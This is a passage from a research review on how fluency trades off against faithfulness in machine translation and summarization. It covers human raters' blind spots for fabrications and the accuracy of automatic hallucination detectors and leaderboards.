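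The resulting curve falls more steeply as naturalness increases, as the theory predicts. But this procedure gives a curve of that general shape for any pool of translations, because putting more weight on naturalness can never lead to a less natural choice. The informative result is that the translations with the best accuracy scores were not always the ones with the most probable German. If they had been, the curve would have shrunk to a single point. All the competing systems fell below the curve, and those that human judges liked best were closest to it. Flamich and colleagues drew the curve only for English to German, so their expectation that the tradeoff is milder between closely related languages remains untested.

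Flamich and colleagues also plotted human ratings for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, without a curve. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the best systems, the more accurate ones were less fluent, most clearly for German and Chinese. The pattern among the best systems is partly true by definition, because they were chosen so that none beat another on both qualities, which means the more accurate of any two must be the less fluent.

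One of those systems, from the translation company Unbabel, had the best automatic scores. Flamich and colleagues say its developers had clearly optimized it for Comet, a measure that compares a translation with the source and a reference translation. Human raters scored it high for accuracy but lower for fluency, and preferred other systems overall. Here the developers seem to have pursued accuracy at the expense of fluency.

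How often fluency and accuracy conflict also depends on which systems are compared. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* found a conflict in at most a third of pairs of real competitors. The researchers also built artificial systems from the same competition's translations by ranking the translations of each sentence by accuracy. The first system took the most accurate translation of every sentence, the second took the second most accurate, and so on. They built another set the same way, ranking by fluency. Among these artificial systems, fluency and accuracy conflicted in 49% to 71% of pairs.

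### Fluent output unrelated to the source

Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, counted translations that read well but had almost nothing to do with the source. They compared 36 systems translating TED talks into English from six languages. Half were statistical systems, which piece translations together from phrases, and half were the neural networks that replaced them.

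One Chinese sentence says that crow parents teach their children these skills too. A neural system trained on general text translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed ."

Such errors made up less than 2% of every system's output, and the true share may be lower, because the automatic fluency test passed many sentences that people had judged disfluent. But the count includes only translations that resembled the reference about as little as an unrelated sentence would. It would exclude an otherwise accurate text with one invented detail, like the cracks in the Mill Road bridge.

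The neural systems made these errors more often than the statistical ones, even though their output overlapped more with human translations in all 18 matched comparisons. So the move to neural translation appears to have improved average output while making this one kind of fabrication more common. When Martindale and colleagues trained the neural systems further on TED talks, the errors became rarer and overall scores generally rose, so reducing the errors did not require less fluent output.

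### A hundred novels

The largest of these samples comes from *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026), which covers 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 source languages. The English versions came from human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma.

They measured fluency as resemblance to novels originally written in English. First they replaced every word with its part of speech, leaving only the grammar. Then they trained a program to tell translated paragraphs from original ones, which it did correctly 76% of the time. The less likely a paragraph was to be a translation, according to this program, the higher its fluency score. For faithfulness they used CometKiwi, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given only the translation and its source.

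The raw correlation between fluency and faithfulness scores was close to zero (−0.04). But longer paragraphs scored lower on both, which raises the correlation and can hide a tradeoff. Griebel and Underwood therefore removed the part of each score predictable from paragraph length and correlated what was left.

| Translations | Correlation after controlling for length |
|---|---|
| All | −0.083 |
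| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

When Griebel and Underwood compared only paragraphs of similar length, the negative relationship still appeared fairly consistently for human translators and Google Translate. For TranslateGemma, it was weaker in these comparisons and often not statistically significant.

These effects are very small, since a correlation of −0.083 means that one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation across all translations is also more negative than the correlation within any of the three kinds of translator, so part of it must come from differences between them. About 28% of human translations scored above 0.5 for fluency, compared with 15% of TranslateGemma's, and more of the human translations combined high fluency with low faithfulness.

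A more basic objection is that both scores are automatic stand-ins for fluency and faithfulness. Suppose a translator keeps the word order of a Russian sentence. The fluency score may fall because the structure is still Russian, while the score from CometKiwi, which leans toward accuracy, may rise because the translation follows the source so closely. If another translator rearranges the sentence without changing its meaning, fluency may go up and CometKiwi down, which would look like a tradeoff even though no content was lost. Griebel and Underwood accept that CometKiwi may partly reward this kind of closeness.

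CometKiwi was checked by translating TranslateGemma's English back into the original languages and comparing the result with the source. Paragraphs with higher CometKiwi scores came back closer to the source. But literal translations may be easier to translate back, so this check may also favor them somewhat.

The fluency measure has a historical bias too. The English novels date from 1800 to 1930, so a machine that writes good modern English may score lower for not matching their older style. Griebel and Underwood also calculated their correlations across different paragraphs, some of which are harder to translate than others, whereas Lim and colleagues compared versions of the same paragraph.

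### Summaries and copying

Research on summaries has mostly compared faithfulness with abstractiveness, which differs from fluency because a copied sentence can also be fluent. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences became more abstractive.

A developer could therefore make a summarizer look more faithful by making it copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested how much copying alone can achieve. They sorted millions of pairs of news sentences and headlines into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the source, then trained a separate copy of the same model, BART, on each group. For each model, three people judged whether each of 200 headlines was faithful.

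The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and judges called its headlines faithful 72% of the time. Copying and faithfulness were 61% and 80% for the second model, 74% and 87% for the third, and 87% and 89% for the fourth. Joining these four points with straight lines gives a curve against which we can compare any other system, as in the table.

| System | Words copied | Judged faithful | Curve at the same level of copying |
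|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict. DAE trains only on the words that a checking program labels as factual. Both made the headlines more faithful than ordinary training did, but neither scored above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such gains come mainly from copying.

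Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Loss Truncation increased copying by about 3.4 points. On this part of the curve, that corresponds to a gain of only 0.6 points in faithfulness, but faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. So copying explains little of the improvement over ordinary training. The comparison does show that a developer could have done about as well by training on more extractive examples. With 200 headlines per system, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

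The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes a headline from each of the four models and chooses the most abstractive one that a checking program accepts as faithful. It copied less than the ordinary model and was slightly more faithful. When human judgments replaced the checking program, 98% of the judgments on the chosen headlines were "faithful", at a similar level of copying. That figure is inflated because the same judgments were used to choose the headlines and to grade them. Still, it shows that for nearly every article, at least one of the four models produced a headline that judges accepted, so the main difficulty was identifying that headline.

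Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of copying without retraining the model. As the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for each run of copied words. For a run of length |f|, the penalty is

$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}.$$

A copied run of h words halves the probability, and a run of 2h words divides it by 16, so the method penalizes long quotations much more than scattered shared words. Inverting the penalty rewards copying.

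In one example, the source reports that a panda cub at the National Zoo made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. Two moderately abstractive summaries got this right. The most abstractive summary said that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

People judged 10,200 of these summaries. For a model trained on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share judged factual fell from 91% with no penalty for copying to 77% with a strong one. Factuality also differed between models at the same level of abstractiveness. At a score of 50% on the researchers' abstractiveness scale, 84% of this model's summaries were judged factual, compared with 57% for a model trained on XSum, a collection of BBC summaries.

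Training examples can explain some of this gap. Dreyer and colleagues trained two models on the same set of summaries but cut the source articles to a total of 800 words for one and 500 for the other. With the 500-word limit, more of the training summaries referred to material missing from the input. At the same level of abstractiveness, the model trained on the shorter inputs was 64% factual, compared with 69% for the other.

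A summary can copy more from its source without becoming harder to read. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that steers a language model toward word pairs from the source. The method improved faithfulness, and human raters saw no loss of readability. However, the model reworded less. It matched 2% of the words that appeared in the human-written summaries but not in the source, down from 4% without the method.

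Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found another tradeoff, though it need not involve fluency. Prompting models to reason explicitly often made their summaries more like human-written ones but could make them less faithful. Models with built-in reasoning tended to write summaries that were more faithful but less like human-written ones.

### Why correlations don't show what training does

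A negative correlation does not show what the developers were training for. A system trained for fluency at the expense of accuracy would appear at one end of the downward slope, and a system trained for the reverse, as Unbabel's seems to have been, would appear at the other. Systems also differ in size, training data and many other respects, any of which could affect both scores.

Training can also reduce faithfulness without creating a correlation between fluency and faithfulness. TranslateGemma's developers included a reward for sounding like a native speaker, and its fluency and faithfulness scores are almost unrelated across paragraphs. If that reward had made all paragraphs equally a little more fluent and a little less faithful, the correlation would be the same. To detect such a change, we would need to compare the model's translations with those of a version trained without the reward.

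Dreyer and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They kept the model and the articles the same and changed only the penalty, so we can attribute the fall from 91% to 77% to the penalty. But the penalty forced the model to reword, which is different from training it to write more fluently. Ladhak and colleagues did vary the training, but their groups of examples can differ in more than how much they copy. In a second dataset, of how-to articles, the sources averaged 92 words in the most extractive group and 51 in the least extractive.

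## Human evaluation: what readers and raters notice

Preference training teaches a model to produce whatever its raters choose, including fluent text that misreports its source if raters prefer it. A rater may choose such a text without noticing the error, or may notice it but care more about other qualities. Clearer instructions might change the choice of a rater who noticed the error, but a rater who missed it needs more time, access to the source or help finding the error. Most studies record only the choice, so their results often don't show whether the rater noticed the error.

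### What lowers an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much particular errors lower the score that people give a text. They collected 900 outputs from human writers and four language models. Each output summarized a news article, described a product from its specifications or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error. A separate group, who never saw the list of errors, scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

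Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, by roughly a point or more. Bad formatting lowered it by 0.76 points, irrelevant material by 0.60 and factual errors by 0.35. Misrepresenting the material in the request, which for a summary means being unfaithful to the article, lowered it by 0.21.

The 0.21 is the penalty for an error that other crowdworkers had noticed, and an error that nobody notices presumably carries no penalty. But the statistical method, a lasso regression, pulls every estimate toward zero, especially for rare errors. This matters most for fluency, which got a weight of zero, because only about 1% of the outputs had grammar or spelling errors, too few to measure their effect. So unfaithfulness counted for little compared with refusal or bad formatting, but this experiment can't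 show whether it counted for less than fluency.

As attention checks, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that the same model had written for another request. Raters scored these lower than the other output in the pair over 97% of the time. But the people marking errors also called them factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then mark errors to match it. If so, people may mark fewer errors in a text that reads well.

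Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, compared fluency and faithfulness more directly. They took 5,000 of the choices between Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released, and had GPT-4 list each summary's features, such as whether it was fluent and how many of its statements the post did not support. They then treated the features like teams in a league. Whenever a rater preferred one summary, each of its features scored a win over each feature of the other summary, except for those the two had in common. From the wins, they estimated a strength p for every feature, such that

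$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Same style as the post | 0.0499 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| No fabricated facts | 0.0377 |
| Two fabricated facts | 0.0142 |
| More than two fabricated facts | 0.0067 |

Having more than two fabricated facts ranked last among the features, while having none ranked only seventh. By the formula, "none" beats "more than two" 85% of the time and "two" 73% of the time. A single fabricated fact was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, so "none" beats "one" between 54% and 69% of the time. Raters rejected summaries with several fabrications, but one invented detail, like the cracks in the Mill Road bridge, seems to have hurt a summary much less.

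The ranking of fluency above faithfulness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature is credited whenever a summary that has it wins, even if the feature didn't cause the win. Fluent summaries also tended to be free of fabrication, so fluency may have been credited for wins that faithfulness caused. In a manual check, GPT-4 was only 89% accurate at detecting fabrications. Such errors make it much harder to distinguish summaries with no fabrications from those with one than from those with many.

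### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a text's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They used hidden instructions to make models respond cautiously or assertively, in simple or complex language, or in their usual manner, producing 1,500 outputs in total. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers then acted as experts and marked errors in 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found errors, excluding refusals.

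| Tone | Unfaithful, by crowdworkers | Unfaithful, by experts | Factually wrong, by crowdworkers | Factually wrong, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked ordinary outputs as unfaithful about a third as often as experts did, and assertive outputs about a seventh as often. Complex language did not widen the gap.

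The experts' figures are rough. The 300 outputs were spread over five tones, which leaves at most about 60 for each, so the difference between 15.2% and 19.3% is about two outputs. The experts also knew what the experiment was testing, and Hosking and colleagues say the experts' labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers, whose figures are based on many more outputs, marked less than a third as many outputs unfaithful in the assertive group as in the cautious one, but the experts found no such drop.

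Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or better answers may sound more assertive. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and raters dislike refusals. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, since the two models differ in other ways.

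All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Assertiveness is also different from fluency, since a cautious text can still read smoothly. The experiment supports a related claim, that people find fewer errors when the wording gives them no reason for doubt.

### Readers who can't check

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how bad translations affect the trust of people who rely on them to read foreign news. They showed 89 adults in the United States five news translations, presented as the work of a single system. After each one, participants rated their trust in it and in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again.

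The three groups saw the same translations except for the fourth, which was good for one group, disfluent for another, and fairly fluent but misleading for the third. The disfluent translation kept more of the meaning than the misleading one, but it lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Even seeing the human version barely changed people's trust in the misleading translation itself, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 after.

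This was a pilot study with about 30 people in each group and one example of each kind of error, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The disfluent translation was also very hard to understand. Half of the participants who had answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one about this translation wrong, and it is reasonable to lose trust in a system whose output makes no sense.

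Martindale and Carpuat checked that people had taken in the false meaning of the misleading translation, but not whether they had understood the human version. Some participants may therefore never have realized that the two disagreed, so the result could mean that readers didn't notice the error rather than that they didn't care.

### What careful checkers miss

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured how much people miss when their only task is to look for errors. They had several GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four freelancers from the hiring site Upwork judged whether each summary was consistent with its story. If we count a summary as faithful when at least three of the four raters in a group judged it consistent,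 the Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers passed 64%. The researchers did the same task and passed 45%.

Subbiah and colleagues then compared three more careful methods. They combined all the errors these methods found, discarded the false alarms, and identified 60 unfaithful summaries.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Three freelancers judge every sentence and explain each error | 35 |
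| Three researchers judge each summary and discuss disagreements | 43 |
| Three freelancers judge a list of possible errors that GPT-4 suggests | 50 |

These detection rates, from 58% to 83%, are probably too high, because the list of 60 errors leaves out any that all three methods missed. The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly, yet missed 25 of the 60. They mostly agreed in missing the same errors, so their high agreement isn't good evidence that their labels are reliable, although agreement is commonly used that way.

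GPT-4's suggestions helped people find the most errors but also led them to reject 15 faithful summaries. Only this method caught that one summary wrongly said a man who turns the main character down calls her a Karen, when in the story his husband does. The errors that every method caught tended to concern a story's main events, while the ones people missed were often small details or slight changes of meaning.

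The newer models' errors were harder to find. In the sentence-by-sentence labels, all three freelancers spotted the error in nine of the 15 unfaithful summaries from older models, but in only five of the 20 from newer ones. Even the newer models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, so raters today may face a harder task than the raters in any of these studies did.

Fiction is an especially hard test because much of its meaning is implied, but professional translators who mark errors for a living also miss some in news, even with the source in front of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave such translators news translations they had already marked up and had them check the marks again, without telling them whose marks they were. The translators deleted about a tenth of their earlier marks. They also added new ones, equal to 30% of the original number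 for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. These figures cover all kinds of error, including awkward wording, so they don't show how many false statements the translators had missed.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for why people miss errors when judging a summary as a whole. A strict rater would call a summary unfaithful if any sentence in it was, but people may accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful. A three-sentence summary with one fabricated sentence would score 0 by the strict rule and 0.67 by averaging.

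To test this, Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four widely used collections, which contain only one label per summary. Averaging the sentence judgments matched the labels better than the strict rule did for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. But a model's mistakes affect an average less than they affect the strict rule, which could produce the same pattern even if people were perfectly strict. The team therefore compared the models' judgments with manual labels for 492 sentences, and concluded that the models made too few mistakes to explain the pattern.

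They also looked for summaries that had been wrongly labeled faithful. Depending on the collection, all five judges had flagged a sentence in between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of these contained stray web page text, which a reader may not consider part of the summary, so not every one is a fabrication that fooled someone.

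If raters score a summary by averaging accuracy across its sentences, a single fabricated sentence lowers the score less in a longer summary. A developer who trains a model on these scores would teach it that one fabrication in a long, otherwise accurate text is acceptable.

### When raters do penalize unfaithfulness

People seem to mind unfaithfulness once they have looked for it. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from crowdworkers who had marked errors using a list of error types, and from others who never saw the list. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Both groups came from the same pool of workers and saw the same outputs, so the difference probably comes from having gone through the list.

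Scoring accuracy and fluency separately also helps. Raters gave the fluent translation with the invented "Himiko monasteries" no points for accuracy. If they had given only a single score for general impression, the fluency might have hidden the invention.

Some projects also require raters to justify their labels. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes annotators who studied examples and passed a quiz on difficult cases before starting. For each sentence they labeled unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the source and explain their reasoning. As a second check, they reviewed labels that language models had flagged as incorrect.

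Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even ordinary preferences can teach a reward model to reward faithfulness. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons between Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. One model got the comparisons on which raters agreed most, one those on which they agreed least, one a range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. The models then scored news summaries that experts had already rated, and Gooding and Mansoor calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

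| Comparisons used for training | Faithfulness | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on the choices raters agreed on most tracked faithfulness best, possibly because raters agree when one summary has an obvious fault, which is sometimes a false statement. The model trained on choices with a range of agreement levels was the best at predicting raters' choices in new comparisons, but it tracked faithfulness less than half as well. So the reward model that best predicts preferences may not be the best measure of faithfulness.

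However, Gooding and Mansoor point out that the random sample had much the same spread of agreement as the deliberately varied one. The models trained on these two samples should have performed similarly, but their correlations with faithfulness were 0.69 and 0.35. Which 2,000 comparisons a model happens to learn from may therefore matter as much as the raters' level of agreement. The poor results for the lowest-agreement comparisons are easier to trust, because the model trained on them did worst on all four qualities.

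### What makes an error visible

Raters notice an error most easily when they can see it in the output alone. For example, a reader can see that a claim has a citation without knowing whether the cited page supports it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed votes from a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and choose the better answer. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning (0.273). These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about answers with many citations.

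Researchers seem to behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that the researchers who voted on its answers to scientific questions clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of those votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. After accounting for length, content and the variety of sources, they found that answers with more citations were slightly less likely to win. These raters had access to the cited sources, but they were also experts judging answers to a different kind of question on a different site, so we can't say which of these differences made them more discerning.

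In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that raters with doctoral-level training marked down answers whose citation numbers didn't match the list of references. Anyone can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so the lower ratings are weak evidence that the raters checked the claims.

When raters can spot an error only by comparing the output with the source, finding it takes time, as DARPA's tests showed in the 1990s. People also speed up as they go. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people correct labels suggested by an AI system. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. When spotting a wrong label required a real understanding of the labeling rules, they were right only 31% of the time. Checking labels differs from checking summaries, but a rater with hundreds of summaries to compare has the same reason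 to hurry.

Raters find errors more easily when something points to them, as GPT-4's list did for the story summaries, but they also accept bad suggestions. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in some translations, at places where none of three earlier annotators had found anything wrong. The professional translators who reviewed these translations left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one translator left 79%.

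Omissions are even harder to notice. A rater who checks every sentence of the output against the source can find them all supported, and has to check the source against the output to find what is missing. Subbiah and colleagues asked their annotators only about details that misrepresented the story or had no support in it, and Zhang and colleagues' test also depends on finding an unsupported sentence, so neither study measures how often people miss omissions.

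## Automatic measures of faithfulness

Checking a summary against its source by hand takes time, and people still miss errors. Developers who want to compare dozens of models on thousands of documents therefore use programs instead. Most of these programs give higher scores for copying and fail to detect omissions, and on hard cases many do little better than chance.

### One summary, five measures

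Here is a new summary of the bridge story from the first section:

> The council voted 5–4 to close the Mill Road bridge from March. Engineers had found cracks in its supports.

The first sentence is accurate. The second is a fabrication, and the summary leaves out the missing funding.

The oldest measures count the words that a summary shares with a reference, a trusted summary written by a person. Suppose the reference is "On Tuesday the council voted 5–4 to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March, but the state has yet to approve the funding." The reference has 25 words, and the summary being scored has 19 words and shares 12 with it. A common formula doubles the number of shared words and divides by the combined word count of the two texts, which gives 24/44, or about 55%.

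| Summary | Shared words | Score | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference, with the vote changed to 6–3 | 24 | 96% | No |
| The source's first sentence, copied | 16 | 78% | No: the funding is missing |
| The new summary, with the cracks | 12 | 55% | No |
| "Mill Road bridge will shut for repairs in March if state money comes through, councillors narrowly decided." | 7 | 33% | Yes |

The only faithful summary in the table has the lowest score, because it uses different words from the reference. Copying words from the source raises the score only where the reference contains the same words.

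SummaC, a measure from 2022, needs no reference. It uses a model that estimates how likely one sentence is to entail another. The simplest version compares every summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. With invented numbers, the calculation for the bridge summary looks like this:

| Summary sentence | Follows from the sentence about the vote | Follows from the sentence about the funding | Highest |
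|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted… | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Engineers had found… | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The average is about 0.5, so mentioning the cracks lowers the score considerably, though it would matter less in a longer summary. The omission doesn't lower the score, because SummaC doesn't measure whether the summary covers the source. Copying sentences from the source is the safest way to score well, because every sentence entails itself. "The bridge will close in March if the state approves the funding" is a fair summary, but it could score badly because it combines both source sentences and follows from neither alone.

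Another family of measures generates questions from the summary, such as "When will the bridge close?" and "What had engineers found?" A program answers them from the source and compares its answers with the summary's. Here the source contains the answer "March" but no answer about the engineers, which exposes the fabrication. The method catches a wrong vote count only if one of the questions is about the vote. Developers can find omissions by generating questions from the source instead, such as "What does the closure depend on?", which can't be answered from the summary. This method also favors copied text, because a simple comparison of answers may treat "by a single vote" and "5–4" as different.

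A trained detector takes the source and the summary and returns a single score. The best known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the software company Vectara. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A user would have to submit the bridge summary's sentences one at a time to find which one caused a low score.

Developers can also give a general-purpose language model the source, the summary and instructions for judging faithfulness. The model returns a verdict, often with reasons. Some methods first have it split the summary into separate claims, such as that the council voted 5–4 or that the bridge closes from March. The instructions can ask the judge to look for omissions, but most cover only unsupported content, so a summary that copies the source does very well. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM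 Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, concede that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying out the article.

### How well the measures agree with people

Tamber and colleagues compared detectors and judges with human labels on four collections of summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a program passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results when each program judged whole summaries.

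| Program | AggreFact (older summarizers) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The programs' accuracies are within ten points of each other on summaries by older, pre-ChatGPT systems but differ much more on summaries by newer language models. HHEM reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though Vectara had trained it partly on other examples from that collection. Splitting the summaries into claims raised HHEM's accuracy to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it to 60.9% on the meeting summaries.

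The low figures in the last column come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to collect hard cases. It started with summaries from Vectara's leaderboard by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and kept only articles for which five popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, checked the resulting 750 summaries of 75 articles against the sources.

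Some of the detectors in the table, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, were used to help choose these articles. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so their accuracy here will be lower than on ordinary summaries. FaithBench shows that the detectors fail on difficult cases, but it can't show how often they fail in normal use.

The annotators sorted hallucinations into three categories:

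- Unwanted hallucinations contradict the source, or add something that is neither in the source nor known to be true. The cracks would count.
- Benign hallucinations are absent from the source but supported by general knowledge or logic, such as calling Paris "the French capital" when the source just says "Paris".
- Questionable cases are those on which reasonable people could disagree, such as describing a council that voted 5–4 as "bitterly divided".

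After the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement between them was 0.749 on a scale where 1 is perfect, counting only the consistent and unwanted labels. It was 0.679 when the benign category was included. Before the discussions, agreement in some batches was as low as zero.

How models rank on faithfulness depends on which categories of hallucination count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third out of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but ranked seventh when all three categories did. About a fifth of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition.

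The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested was RAGAS, which used GPT-4o to check each summary claim by claim and had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labeled consistent. On these hard cases, a detector's "consistent" label is therefore weak evidence that a summary is faithful.

How researchers treat unclear cases also affects the results. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent, while Tamber and colleagues left both out. With similar instructions, GPT-4o scored 56.2% in the first test and 62.5% in the second.

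### Giving the judge examples

Tamber and colleagues also propose a better judge, FaithJudge. Before it assesses a summary, it receives other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. On FaithBench, it received the other nine summaries of each article.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. The test covered 599 summaries, excluding the benign and questionable ones. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. When Tamber and colleagues added the excluded summaries and counted them as unfaithful, accuracy fell to 77.6%.

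Models summarizing the same article often make errors in the same places, so the marked examples may work partly as an answer key. They are useful for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but they don't help someone with a new document, because people would first have to mark errors in several summaries of it.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has ranked language models with its detector, HHEM, since 2023. Each model receives the same articles and instructions. It must summarize each article using only the text provided, without inferring anything, in no more than a fifth of the article's length. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate but reports them separately, so that readers can see whether a model has a low rate because it declined the difficult articles.

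The length limit stops a model from copying the whole article but not from copying a few sentences. The ranking also doesn't penalize a summary for missing the point. A model that always returned the opening sentence would probably do very well.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles that models summarize for its *Hallucination Leaderboard* because the best models had become hard to tell apart. That August, the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, a difference of about five summaries in a thousand.

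| | Old dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | More than 7,700 |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Material | Mostly news and encyclopedia articles | Also law, medicine, finance and technical manuals |
| Lowest rates | 0.6% to 1.1% | 3.3% |

The articles in the new dataset are harder, so the higher rates don't mean that models got worse. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones. Models probably make more errors on such material, but the detector may too, and Vectara's announcement gives no figures for the detector's accuracy on the new articles.

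False alarms matter a lot when hallucination rates are this low. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never fabricates anything will have a measured hallucination rate of 3%, close to the best score on the leaderboard. If the detector also flags reworded summaries more often than copied ones, the ranking will favor models that copy.

Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking of FaithBench's ten models with a ranking based on human labels. The two disagreed on 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while FaithJudge's ranking disagreed with the human one on six. A random ranking would disagree on about 22. However, the leaderboard positions that Bao and colleagues list for the same models disagree with their own human labels on only five pairs. The two teams combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed in the meantime,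 but the gap between 16 and five suggests that small differences in rank mean little.

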